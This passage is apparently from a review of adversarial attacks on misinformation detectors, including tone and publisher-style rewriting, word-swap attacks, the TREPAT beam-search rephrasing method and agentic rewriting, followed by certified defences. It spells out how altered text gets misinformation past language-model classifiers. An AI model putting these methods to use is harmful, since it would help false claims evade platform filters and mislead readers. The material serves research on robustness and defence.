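Tahmasebi and colleagues call this reasonably high consistency, which is fair for the neutral articles, though ten is a small sample. A model that changed facts in a quarter of its rewrites would still keep the facts intact in all ten about one time in eighteen.

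Changed facts are a bigger problem for the attack that lowered RoBERTa's score by 21.5 points, because that attack rewrote every real article in a negative tone. If three in ten negative rewrites change a fact, the label "real" may no longer be correct for about 13 of the 45 real articles. The altered quotations probably didn't affect RoBERTa's predictions, since such detectors respond little to changed facts. The change in tone is still the most likely cause of its new predictions, but some of them may have been correct by accident.

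### Confident and wrong

If a detector has low confidence in its label for a restyled article, it can pass the article to a person. Singh tested whether detectors are less confident when they are wrong, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on Wu and colleagues' restyled articles. None of the models had been trained on the task. Each model chose between "real" and "fake" as two lettered options, and its confidence was the probability it gave to its answer.

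A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To measure this, Singh sorted the $n$ predictions into ten bins by confidence. Write $B_m$ for the predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ for the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ for their average confidence. The expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|.$$

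Suppose a model is 95% confident about 60 articles and gets 57 right, or 95%. It is 75% confident about 40 others and gets 22 right, or 55%. The first bin adds nothing to the error and the second adds $0.4 \times 0.20$, for a total of 0.08. If the model were 95% confident about all 100 and got 37 right, the error would be 0.58.

In the next table, the strongest attack is whichever of the four publisher combinations lowered accuracy most. The last column averages all four.

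| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy under strongest attack | Calibration error on originals | Calibration error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolitiFact | LLaMA-3-8B | 74% | 33% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| PolitiFact | Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 32% | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| PolitiFact | Mistral-7B | 74% | 37% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| GossipCop | LLaMA-3-8B | 60% | 33% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| GossipCop | Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 31% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
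| GossipCop | Mistral-7B | 59% | 36% | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| LUN | LLaMA-3-8B | 87% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| LUN | Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 41% | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| LUN | Mistral-7B | 77% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Every model fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and the 95% confidence intervals were also entirely below 50%. Picking the worst of four attacks after seeing the results exaggerates this a little, mainly on PolitiFact, which has 90 articles. The clearest example of the danger is LLaMA-3-8B on LUN, whose confidence predicted its accuracy almost perfectly on the original articles but was close to useless as a guide on the restyled ones.

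Singh also extracted each model's provisional answer after every layer. On original articles, the models became overconfident soon after their answers settled, and the last few layers lowered their confidence again. On restyled articles, this correction failed, and confidence stayed near 95% while accuracy stalled around or below chance.

The paper doesn't give separate results for real and fake articles, and Singh leaves open whether the models reversed the labels or just made most of their errors on one class. The accuracy alone partly answers this. If a model labels a share $r$ of the real articles and a share $f$ of the fake ones correctly, its accuracy on a balanced set is $(r+f)/2$. An accuracy below 50% means that $r < 1 - f$, so the model called a larger share of the fake articles real than of the real ones. A general bias towards one label can't produce that by itself.

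The models might also do badly at any task on the restyled articles, because the prose is unlike most of what they have processed. Singh says the most important experiment left to do is a control that gives the models the same rewrites but a different task, such as identifying the topic. If they could still do that, the rewriting would have damaged their judgement of truth in particular.

### Neutral or sensational

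Singh also compared individual tones. Sensational and emotionally charged rewrites raised calibration error by between 0.22 and 0.40 and cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. Neutral and objective rewrites changed calibration error by between −0.03 and +0.10, and on GossipCop they raised accuracy slightly. This seems to contradict Tahmasebi and colleagues, who found neutral rewriting the most harmful.

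The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Singh | Tahmasebi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting model | GPT-3.5 | Apparently LLaMA-3.1-8B |
| Instruction | Rewrite in a given tone | Rewrite in a given tone, without changing facts or length |
| Emotional tones | Sensational, emotionally triggering | Positive, negative |
| Articles | Training articles | Test articles |
| Classes rewritten | Both, in the same tone | Both, in the same tone |
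| Main measures | Calibration error and accuracy | F1 and flips |

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. In Tahmasebi and colleagues' counts, emotional rewriting made LLaMA-3.1-8B more likely to answer "fake". The model had started with a strong bias towards "real", so this shift also corrected many of its errors. Under positive rewriting, it correctly classified 242 fewer real GossipCop articles but 171 more fake ones. Its F1 barely changed, even though many of its answers did.

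Singh's results are also consistent with a push toward calling articles fake. If these models had called every sensational article fake, they would have been right half of the time and kept 56% to 85% of their accuracy on the original test articles. They kept 58% to 83%. Singh suggests a similar mechanism, in which GPT-3.5's sensational rewrites share an alarmist tone that makes them all read like fake news.

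The push also explains how the publisher attack gets accuracy below chance. Rewriting both classes in one tone moves the predictions for both in the same direction, so accuracy tends towards 50%, while the publisher attack moves them in opposite directions, each towards the wrong label. Tahmasebi and colleagues' counts allow a rough check. LLaMA-3.1-8B correctly classifies 361 of the negative versions of real GossipCop articles and 201 of the neutral versions of fake ones, which is 35% of the total. That is within the 31% to 36% range that Singh's models scored on GossipCop under the strongest publisher attack.

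There is still some disagreement between results. Neutral rewriting cut LLaMA-3.1-8B's correct answers on GossipCop by 8%, while sober rewriting did not reduce accuracy in Singh's test. GPT-3.5 was also limited to 512 word pieces per rewrite, so it must have shortened many long articles, with unknown effects on the results. Resolving the disagreement would require testing the same rewrites on the same models and reporting the results separately for real and fake articles.

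### Traces of machine writing

All these attacks replace human prose with a language model's, so a detector might be reacting to signs of machine writing instead of the new style. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed how strong this reaction can be in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They trained detectors on human-written real news, human-written fake news and fake news generated by ChatGPT. On their version of GossipCop, RoBERTa-large correctly classified 80.91% of the human-written real articles, but only 24.24% of real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

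The training data explain this well, because every machine-written article in them was fake, which made machine writing a perfect clue. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased real news to them, the 24.24% rose to 90.70%.

Wu and colleagues' baseline detectors couldn't have learned that clue, because they trained on the original articles from datasets released before ChatGPT. In the attack, GPT-3.5 rewrote both real and fake articles, so signs of machine writing couldn't help a detector distinguish them. Machine writing could still make the articles harder to classify because it was unfamiliar to the detectors. To measure that effect, a tester needs to have the same model paraphrase the articles without changing their style.

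Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, come fairly close to this control, although they used short texts instead of articles. They paraphrased true and false statements about COVID-19 with three models. BERT's F1 fell from 93.0 to 92.2 with GPT, 90.2 with Llama and 87.7 with Pegasus, an older model originally designed for summarising text. All 17 of their detectors did worse on the paraphrases. On the political statements in LIAR, F1 rose in some cases and fell in others, but no detector had an F1 above 28 on the six truth ratings, so we can conclude little from those results.

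Das and Dodge suggest that paraphrasing may mislead detectors by shifting a text's sentiment. In one example, Llama's paraphrase turned a warning about COVID hoaxes into a helpful tip, and BERT's label changed from fake to true. But only about 7% of the GPT paraphrases had a large sentiment shift, and they didn't test whether those were the ones detectors misclassified. Pegasus's paraphrases hurt detection the most and, on the COVID-19 texts, also strayed furthest from the original meaning, so lost content could explain part of the effect.

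If plain paraphrasing also costs classifiers about 1 to 5 points on longer texts, that is far too little to explain the loss on LUN. It could explain RoBERTa's 3-point loss on GossipCop, which may therefore have nothing to do with the styles of the *National Enquirer* or CNN.

For models without training on the task, Singh's sober rewrites are a better control, because GPT-3.5 wrote both those and the sensational ones, and the sober ones hurt performance little. Tahmasebi and colleagues provide a smaller piece of evidence. They took PolitiFact articles that had already been rewritten and rewrote them again in a neutral tone. LLaMA-3.1-8B's F1 stayed within 2 points of its score after a single neutral rewrite, so the extra machine writing made no clear difference when the final tone was the same.

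### The age of the models tested

None of these experiments uses a 2026 frontier model as the detector. Wu and colleagues' strongest general-purpose model was GPT-3.5, and those tested by Singh and by Tahmasebi and colleagues have at most 8 billion parameters. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field and finds comparatively little, though growing, research on language models as the vulnerable part of a detection system. It also warns that a model used as a judge can mistake fluent writing and coherent reasoning for truth. Better prose from newer rewriting models would make this problem worse.

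The closest thing to a current result is the test of 50 stories in which GPT-5.2 labelled more real entertainment stories as fake after they were rewritten as hard news. Neutral rewriting left LLaMA-3.1-8B's results on real GossipCop articles almost unchanged. The increase with GPT-5.2 could be due to chance in such a small test, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models respond to tone in the same direction as smaller ones.

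## Word swaps and language-model rewriting compared

Researchers have mostly tested word swaps and restyling on different texts, with different detectors and measures, so their results don't show which kind of attack is more effective. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024, revised 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, Piotr Przybyła, Euan McGill and Horacio Saggion, who also built XARELLO, introduce an attack called TREPAT and test both word swaps and a language model's rephrasings on BODEGA's texts and victim classifiers.

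### How TREPAT works

When a language model rephrases a sentence, it usually makes several changes at once, and the classifier may react to only one of them. TREPAT takes the rephrasing apart to find out which changes matter:

1. It splits the text at line breaks and sentence ends. It also splits at dashes, colons, commas and quotation marks if the pieces have at least 60 characters. In early tests, shorter pieces gave the language model too little context, and it lost some of the meaning.
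2. A language model writes several rephrasings of each piece.
3. An edit-distance algorithm compares each rephrasing with the original and lists the differences as separate changes.
4. TREPAT discards changes that only add or only delete words, and those that cover more than two thirds of the piece or a third of the whole text.
5. It applies the remaining changes one at a time in a beam search. Every new version is a query, and TREPAT keeps the five versions that most lower the victim's score for the original class. It stops when the prediction changes. If it runs out of changes first, the language model rephrases the best version so far.

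One example starts from "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." A small language model rephrased this as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease", which TREPAT breaks into three changes:

- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

TREPAT can try the three changes one at a time, then in pairs, then all together, so this sentence has at most seven altered versions. An article with 40 available changes has about a trillion, far too many to test without a beam search. One-for-one word swaps couldn't produce the second change, because it replaces three words with two.

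Przybyła, McGill and Saggion also tested direct rephrasing, a simpler version that skips steps 3 to 5 and uses the rephrased pieces as they are, without trying to undo the changes that made no difference.

The choice of language model mattered little. Of six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the smallest did best on rumours and news articles. The team chose OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, because its developers are unusually open about how they built it. They then compared six instructions, including plain rephrasing, simplifying, and making the text more or less formal. An informal style worked best on news articles, propaganda sentences and fact-checking claims, and a formal style worked best on Twitter threads. In each case the best instruction moved the text away from its usual style.

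### Results with 50 queries

Platforms don't publish how many posts they accept from one user, but outside estimates range from 10 to 100 a day, so the main test allows 50 queries per text. The table gives the results against BERT. Each cell shows the BODEGA score, which combines label changes with similarity in meaning and spelling, followed by the share of predictions that changed. The headings give the average text length.

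| Attack | Propaganda (24 words) | Fact checking (41 words) | Rumours (320 words) | Hyperpartisan news (709 words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.2307; 35% | 0.2289; 31% | 0.0271; 5% | 0.0000; 0% |
| BERT-ATTACK, words in random order | 0.2260; 35% | 0.1216; 17% | 0.0292; 6% | 0.0732; 11% |
| BeamAttack | 0.1711; 24% | 0.0876; 10% | 0.0308; 4% | 0.0000; 0% |
| Direct rephrasing | 0.1560; 56% | 0.3783; 64% | 0.0987; 17% | 0.2646; 30% |
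| Full TREPAT | 0.2307; 39% | 0.3348; 44% | 0.1176; 14% | 0.1719; 19% |

On the short propaganda sentences, BERT-ATTACK and full TREPAT tie. On the long news articles, BERT-ATTACK scores zero and direct rephrasing scores 0.2646.

The zero is due more to the query limit than to a weakness of word swaps. BERT-ATTACK uses one query per word to rank the words before it tries any replacement. That takes about 25 queries for an average propaganda sentence, which leaves about 25 for swaps. An average news article has hundreds of words to rank, so the attack runs out of queries before it changes anything.

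BeamAttack shows how much the limit matters. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, let it make as many queries as it needed against BERT on the same news task. It changed every prediction and scored 0.84, using over 4,000 queries per article. With 50 queries it changed none. (The 50-query test also used a narrower search, but no setting could have ranked a long article within the limit.)

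Przybyła, McGill and Saggion compared attacks at limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, averaging the scores over all tasks and victim classifiers. Both versions of TREPAT were clearly ahead at the three lower limits, but BeamAttack was ahead at 250.

A better comparison for news articles is the version of BERT-ATTACK that skips the ranking and takes words in random order, because it can start making swaps immediately. Its BODEGA score against BERT was 0.0732, far below that of direct rephrasing. Against Gemma 2B, it changed 28% of the predictions, while direct rephrasing changed 23%. Direct rephrasing still had the higher BODEGA score, 0.2016 compared with 0.1855, because its edits scored much higher for meaning (0.91 compared with 0.67).

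That difference in meaning scores looks suspicious because the word-swapping attack left over 99% of the characters in these articles unchanged. BERT-ATTACK had a similarly low score in its earlier comparison with BeamAttack. If the word swaps had scored 0.91 for meaning, the attack's BODEGA score would have been about 0.25, higher than that of direct rephrasing. Rephrasing's advantage on long texts is therefore convincing against BERT but much less certain against Gemma 2B.

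### Fifteen settings out of sixteen

Across the four tasks and four victims, one of the two TREPAT versions had the highest score in 15 of the 16 settings, counting a tie on propaganda. The exception was propaganda with Gemma 7B as the victim, where BERT-ATTACK scored 0.2502 and full TREPAT 0.2379.

This count gives TREPAT two chances in each setting. Full TREPAT alone matches or beats all three word-swapping attacks in 13 settings, and direct rephrasing alone beats them in 12. Both results are still good, but some of the margins are tiny. On fact checking with Gemma 2B, for example, full TREPAT scored 0.2392 and BERT-ATTACK 0.2352.

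Direct rephrasing did better than full TREPAT on claims and news articles against every victim. Full TREPAT did better on propaganda, and on rumours against all victims except the BiLSTM. A propaganda sentence is often a single piece, so direct rephrasing rewrites most of it and greatly reduces its character similarity to the original. In a news article, the same amount of rewriting changes only a small part of the text.

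The larger victim models were again no more robust overall. The Gemma models were harder to attack than BERT on claims and news articles, but easier on propaganda and rumours.

### What the annotators preferred

Two linguists compared TREPAT's altered texts with those of the best word-swapping attack in each setting. They judged 350 cases in which both attacks had succeeded, without knowing which attack had produced which text. For each case they chose the version that better preserved the meaning and the one that seemed more natural. The table gives the share of clear preferences that went to TREPAT:

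| | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours | Hyperpartisan news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better at preserving the meaning | 64% | 66% | 69% | 75% |
| More natural | 53% | 40% | 52% | 59% |

Both linguists judged a quarter of the cases. Where both had a clear preference, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the judgements of naturalness are not very reliable. The results for propaganda and rumours are close to a tie. The preference on meaning is stronger and goes the same way in all four tasks, although the rumour and news results come from only 41 and 44 cases.

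These are also relative judgements, so a preference for TREPAT doesn't mean its text kept the meaning or the label. In one propaganda example, the original sentence describes Sleipnir, a horse in Norse mythology, as having eight legs. BERT-ATTACK changed this to "six legs", and TREPAT changed it to "eight hooves!" TREPAT's version is more accurate, but its tone is bizarre.

Fact checking was the only task where the linguists found word swaps more natural than language-model rewrites. In the claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters*, for example, TREPAT kept the correct year but changed "an american 1986 film" to "an american 1986 american movie".

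Przybyła, McGill and Saggion link such repetitions to language models' tendency to make things up, but Step 3 seems a likelier cause. Suppose the model wrote "a 1986 american movie". Comparing this with the original would produce two changes, "an american" to "a" and "film" to "american movie". Applying only the second gives the clumsy phrase above. Splitting a rephrasing into separate changes keeps more of the original text, but it can apply only half of a change in word order.

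This can also damage the meaning. In another example, the claim was that Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and the evidence was that the team had selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT's version of the evidence mentions the draft twice but omits the team. The paper presents this as a problem of repetition, but the omission is worse because the evidence no longer connects him to the 49ers, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right.

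### How the three kinds of attack differ

TREPAT can prompt for an informal style, but this is a different test from rewriting an article in the manner of CNN. Even direct rephrasing left successful news examples with a character similarity of about 0.98, so it can have reworded only a small part of each article. TREPAT also uses the victim classifier's outputs to decide when to stop, while style rewriting produces one new article without feedback.

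| | Word swaps | TREPAT's local rephrasing | Style rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of change | One word | A phrase or a piece of a sentence | The whole article |
| Access to the victim | Usually its score | Its score | None |
| Queries | Tens to thousands per text | At most 50 in the main test | None |
| Text length | Costs rise with length | Works on short and long texts, with the largest lead on long ones | Designed for whole articles |
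| Typical damage to meaning | A wrong name, number or date, or an opposite | Lost or repeated information | Altered quotations, softened claims, possibly invented details |
| Fluency | Odd word choices and grammar errors | Mixed, with clumsy repetitions in claims | Usually smooth |
| Cue removed | A few words that the victim relies on | The wording of a few phrases, including how formal they are | The tone or publisher's style of the whole article |

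The last row affects how to interpret a failure. A detector that fails after one swap may depend too heavily on one word, though its general handling of style may be sound, whereas one that fails after a restyling probably relies on tone throughout the article. A failure under TREPAT could have either explanation, because an informal phrase could change the prediction through its style or simply by removing an important word.

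Word swaps can also add a misleading cue. Among 6,503 successful BeamAttack examples, Fazla and colleagues found "facts" used as a substitute in 559 and "advertisement" in 488. They suggest that "facts" makes a text look more factual to the classifier. Most of the successful examples needed only one changed word, but the new word did not always make sense. In a claim that the band Rage Against the Machine had "stopped being together", BeamAttack replaced "together" with "pants".

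Some evidence from outside misinformation detection suggests that paraphrases preserve the correct answer more often than word swaps do. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions, reviewed its altered texts to remove invalid ones, keeping 69% of the word-substitution variants and 93% of those that paraphrased a single segment. The word-substitution attack could make up to 256 queries per question, four times the paraphrase attack's limit, so its longer search may have contributed to the difference.

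Rewrites become less faithful to the original text as the language model gets more freedom. *Truth over Tricks* (2025), a study of the shortcuts that misinformation detectors learn, compared three ways of producing new versions of a text. Paraphrasing was the most faithful, freer rewriting sometimes added invented details, and open-ended generation added many. Whether the label still holds after a rewrite therefore depends partly on the instruction and on how much of the text the model may change.

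### Why the published figures can't be ranked

BeamAttack's 100% success, TREPAT's score of 0.26 and a 38-point loss of F1 measure different things, so they can't be ranked in a single list.

The BODEGA score penalizes extensive rewording and the success rate doesn't, so the two can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. On the propaganda task with Gemma 7B as the victim, direct rephrasing changed 75% of the predictions, more than any of the other four attacks, but had the lowest BODEGA score.

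A restyling attack that fooled the detector on every article, with a semantic score of 0.7 and a character score of 0.3, would get a BODEGA score of 0.21. Direct rephrasing scored higher, at 0.2646, though it fooled BERT on only 30% of the news articles.

The separate parts of the BODEGA score can also be misleading. Przybyła and colleagues average the semantic and character scores only over texts whose prediction changed. With 50 queries, BeamAttack had the highest semantic score of the five attacks against BERT on fact checking (0.90), but it succeeded on only 10% of the texts. These were probably the easiest ones, where a small edit was enough.

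F1 loss can understate how many answers an attack changes, because newly correct answers offset new mistakes. For example, when Tahmasebi and colleagues gave GossipCop articles a positive tone, LLaMA-3.1-8B changed its answer on 501 of the 1,584 articles, but its F1 fell by only 2 points. BODEGA would count those changes as a success rate of 32%.

Singh describes the largest loss under the publisher attack as "up to roughly 38%", which could be mistaken for a relative loss. The score fell from 71.0 to 32.6, a drop of 38 percentage points, or 54% of the original score.

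Many of these studies, including the publisher attack and TREPAT's main test, also alter texts from both classes. Neither of these two gives a separate figure for the share of fake articles that the classifier starts to label as real.

To rank the attacks fairly, researchers would need to test each one on the same fake articles, against the same detector and with the same number of queries. They would then count the articles that the detector labels as real and that human readers confirm still make the claim the fact-checkers rejected.

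*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) uses part of this design for single claims, testing synonym swaps, neutral paraphrases and informal rewrites on the same fact-checking systems. The synonym swaps change words at a fixed rate of 10%, without searching for the words that most affect the system's output. This makes the edits themselves easier to compare, but it doesn't show what each kind could achieve with feedback from the system.

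### When the platform gives only a verdict

TREPAT's beam search needs a continuous score, such as "27% credible", to decide which versions to keep, but platforms seldom reveal one. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion required the score deliberately, so that a platform could test its own filter with TREPAT but an outsider couldn't easily use it for attacks. The limit of 50 queries is therefore realistic, but a real attacker would usually get less information from each query.

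*LBA* describes a word-swapping attack that uses only the victim model's predicted label, not its confidence scores, and reports that it did better than earlier attacks of this kind on models from BERT to GPT-4o.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting under similar conditions on four systems that check political claims against retrieved evidence. GPT-4o rewrote each claim, and a second agent revised the instructions after each failure. The attack could make at most ten queries per claim and received only a true-or-false verdict. Against three modern systems, it succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims, compared with 15% to 36% without the revised instructions.

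Four older attacks that edit words or characters reached at most 3.9% against the same three systems. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The older attacks need a classifier's scores, so they searched for edits on a substitute RoBERTa classifier and got no feedback from the real systems. They also had only ten queries, probably too few for an attack like TextFooler to finish ranking the words in a typical claim. The low figure is therefore weak evidence about how well word swaps would do with proper access.

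The success rates for rewriting are also uncertain. The check that rewrites kept the original claim relied on GPT-4o, which had also written them, and on two automatic similarity scores. Nobody checked the final attack texts by hand. Successful rewrites tended to be more hedged than the originals, which can change what a claim asserts. The systems also search the web and use language models, so a system may give different verdicts on the same claim from one run to the next. Submitting each unaltered claim ten times would show how many of the successes come from this variation alone.

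## Defences against word substitution

The most direct way to protect a classifier from word swaps is to train it on altered texts with their original labels. A defender can also replace each group of synonyms with a single word before classification, so that swapping one synonym for another has no effect. A third option is to prove that no swap from a fixed list can change the prediction.

### Training on substituted texts

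Ideally, adversarial training finds the altered version of each training text that the classifier gets most wrong, and trains on that version. Write $B(x)$ for the allowed alterations of a text $x$ with label $y$, and $L_\theta$ for the loss of a classifier with weights $\theta$. The aim is then

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{x' \in B(x)} L_\theta(x', y).$$

Finding the inner maximum takes the most computation, because the search for altered texts has to start again whenever the weights change, so most defenders use methods that need less.

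Training on random word swaps takes the least computation of these defences. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added four randomly altered copies of each IMDB review to the training data. A convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%. Random copies cover only a tiny part of $B(x)$, and the network still failed when the attack changed many words at once.

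In their paper on synonym encoding, Wang and colleagues ran the PWWS attack on a trained classifier until they had altered texts equal in number to 10% of the training set, then retrained the classifier with these added. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under PWWS rose from 40.7% to 52.2%, but a convolutional network's rose only from 4.4% to 5.3%, even though it had been trained on texts altered by the same attack. They suspect that there were too few altered texts.

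Their results on AG's News suggest another reason. PWWS altered texts to fool the original convolutional network, which classified 37.5% of them correctly. The retrained network classified 86.5% of the same texts correctly, but its accuracy fell to 52.0% when PWWS attacked it directly. Retraining had corrected most of the original mistakes, but a new search found other alterations that fooled the retrained network.

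A faster method, projected gradient descent (PGD), skips the search through real words and moves the word vectors a short way in the direction that raises the loss. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared defences of this kind on BERT and two related models. On film-review sentences, PGD training raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.59% to 8.73%, and DeBERTa's from 8.57% to 8.73%. The moved vectors usually correspond to no word, so training on them may protect poorly against attacks that use real words. Some methods keep each vector among those of the word's synonyms, but these need a synonym list in advance.

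Wang and Lin got better results by adjusting the classifier's confidence during training, a method that needs no synonym list. They also warn that an overconfident classifier can look robust when it isn't. If its confidence score stays near 100% after every edit, an attack like TextFooler can't use the score to choose its edits.

### Giving synonyms the same code

Synonym encoding replaces each word with a code that it shares with its synonyms. Wang and colleagues build the codes from counter-fitted word vectors, in which antonyms lie far apart:

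1. Sort the dictionary from the most common word to the rarest.
2. Take the next word without a code and find up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5.
3. If any of these neighbours has a code, give the word the code of the closest one. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code.
4. Give the same code to all neighbours that don't have one yet, and return to step 2.

The classifier then trains as usual on encoded text. Suppose "shocking", "startling" and "appalling" share the code "shocking". TextFooler can still change "the shocking report" to "the startling report", but the classifier receives the same input both times.

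The table gives accuracy on unaltered text, then accuracy under PWWS. The attacked samples had only 200 texts per dataset, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Dataset | Classifier | Normal training | Adversarial training | Synonym encoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | Convolutional network | 88.7%; 4.4% | 89.1%; 5.3% | 86.8%; 71.1% |
| IMDB | BERT | 92.3%; 40.7% | 92.5%; 52.2% | 89.5%; 89.3% |
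| AG's News | Convolutional network | 92.3%; 37.5% | 92.2%; 52.0% | 89.7%; 80.5% |
| AG's News | BERT | 94.6%; 68.0% | 94.7%; 78.0% | 94.1%; 88.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers (ten topics) | Convolutional network | 68.4%; 10.3% | 69.3%; 12.5% | 65.8%; 52.6% |
| Yahoo! Answers (ten topics) | BERT | 77.7%; 34.3% | 76.5%; 47.5% | 76.2%; 66.8% |

Synonym encoding lowers accuracy by at most 3 points here and protects far better than adversarial training. But the test favours it, because the synonym sets for all the methods came from the same counter-fitted vectors. With their usual sources of replacements, PWWS and BERT-ATTACK would often choose words whose codes differ from those of the original words.

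Giving more words the same code would block more swaps, but it soon groups words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues tested giving every word the same code as its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Starting with the most common words probably helps to prevent this, because words like "good" and "bad" can get their own codes before a chain of rarer words connects them.

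Wang and colleagues argue that losing fine distinctions between words does little harm. When they replaced 10% of the words in AG's News texts with random ones, a normally trained network lost only 2.4% of its accuracy. This result is more reassuring for sorting news by topic than for detecting fake news, because the classifier can't respond to a swap between two words that share a code, even when the swap changes the correct label.

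### Proving that no swap works

Both of these defences could still fail against a better search. A certificate rules that out for a defined set of alterations. For each word $x_i$, Jia and colleagues define a list $S(x,i)$ of allowed words, which includes $x_i$ itself. The set to check is

$$B(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every position } i\}.$$

The lists follow the genetic attack's choice of neighbours, but they all depend on the original text, so repeated swaps can't move a word further and further from the original.

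A ten-word sentence with five options for each word has $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ versions. The median IMDB review has about $10^{31}$, far too many to test one by one.

Interval bounds can prove, without testing every version of a sentence, that word substitutions won't change its label. For example, a toy classifier might give each word a number and label a sentence fake if the numbers add up to more than zero. A ten-word sentence with five options for each word has 9,765,625 versions. The lowest possible total is the sum of the smallest value for each word, which takes 50 look-ups to find. If that total is 0.4, all the versions get the label "fake".

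For a real network, Jia and colleagues take the lowest and highest value of each word-vector coordinate across the allowed words, which gives a box that contains all their vectors. They then calculate what range of values can come out of each layer. For an output $a^\top z + b$ with each input $z_j$ between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, the range is $\mu \pm r$, where

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}a^\top(\ell + u) + b, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}|a|^\top(u - \ell).$$

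If the correct label wins throughout the final range, no allowed swap can change it.

The ranges are often wider than necessary. If $z$ lies between 0 and 1, then $z - z$ is always 0, but a method that bounds each term separately gives a range from −1 to 1. This looseness builds up from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow, by minimising a mix of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss.

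They proved that their convolutional network correctly classified every allowed version of 74.2% of 1,000 IMDB reviews. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so its accuracy against the worst allowed substitutions lies between the two figures. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made each pass through the training data take two to four times as long. Checking certificates for the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

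Interval training can reduce accuracy more on other tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an LSTM's accuracy on unaltered Yahoo! Answers texts fell from 71.6% to 51.2%. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies interval bounds to character edits as well as synonyms. But the ranges become useless in deep models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from interval bounds on BERT.

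### Certifying a vote

Randomised smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works with BERT. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word with a random choice from a list of up to 100 related words, classifies the result, repeats this thousands of times, and returns the most frequent label. Hauser and colleagues' vote over eight altered copies is similar but has no proof of robustness.

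The proof depends on how much the lists overlap. If an attacker changes "shocking" to "startling", the random replacement comes from the list for "startling". If the two lists share 99 of their 100 words, the change can affect the outcome in at most 1% of the draws. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the list for word $i$ and the list for any of its allowed synonyms. Even if the attacker swaps every word, the vote for any label can move by at most

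$$q = 1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

With two classes, the prediction is safe if the correct label's share of the vote is above $\tfrac{1}{2} + q$. For ten words with an overlap of 0.99 each, $q$ is 0.096, so a share of 59.6% is enough. If the overlap is 0.90 for each word, $q$ is 0.65 and even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

Longer texts are harder to certify. For the 885-word articles in TextFooler's fake news test, the average overlap would have to be above 99.9%. Long texts can be certified only if most words have no listed synonyms or have exactly the same list as their synonyms.

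Ye and colleagues can't calculate the vote exactly, so they estimate it from 5,000 random draws and accept a 1% chance of certifying a text wrongly. On IMDB, they certified 87.35% of reviews for a smoothed BERT, while an ordinary BERT had 20.1% accuracy when attacked with TextFooler. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a platform would have to run the vote on every post to benefit from it.

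Longer lists overlap more, which makes the proof easier, but they also add less suitable words. For a convolutional network on IMDB, Ye and colleagues found:

| Maximum words per list | Accuracy on unaltered text | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

The loss between lists of 20 and 100 words was less than a point, but *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a case in which SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82%. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews. The paper presents this as clearly better than earlier methods, but Ye and colleagues had reported 87.35%, so the tests must have differed. A certified accuracy means little unless readers know which substitution lists were used,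 because shorter lists are easier to certify.

### Certificates since 2025

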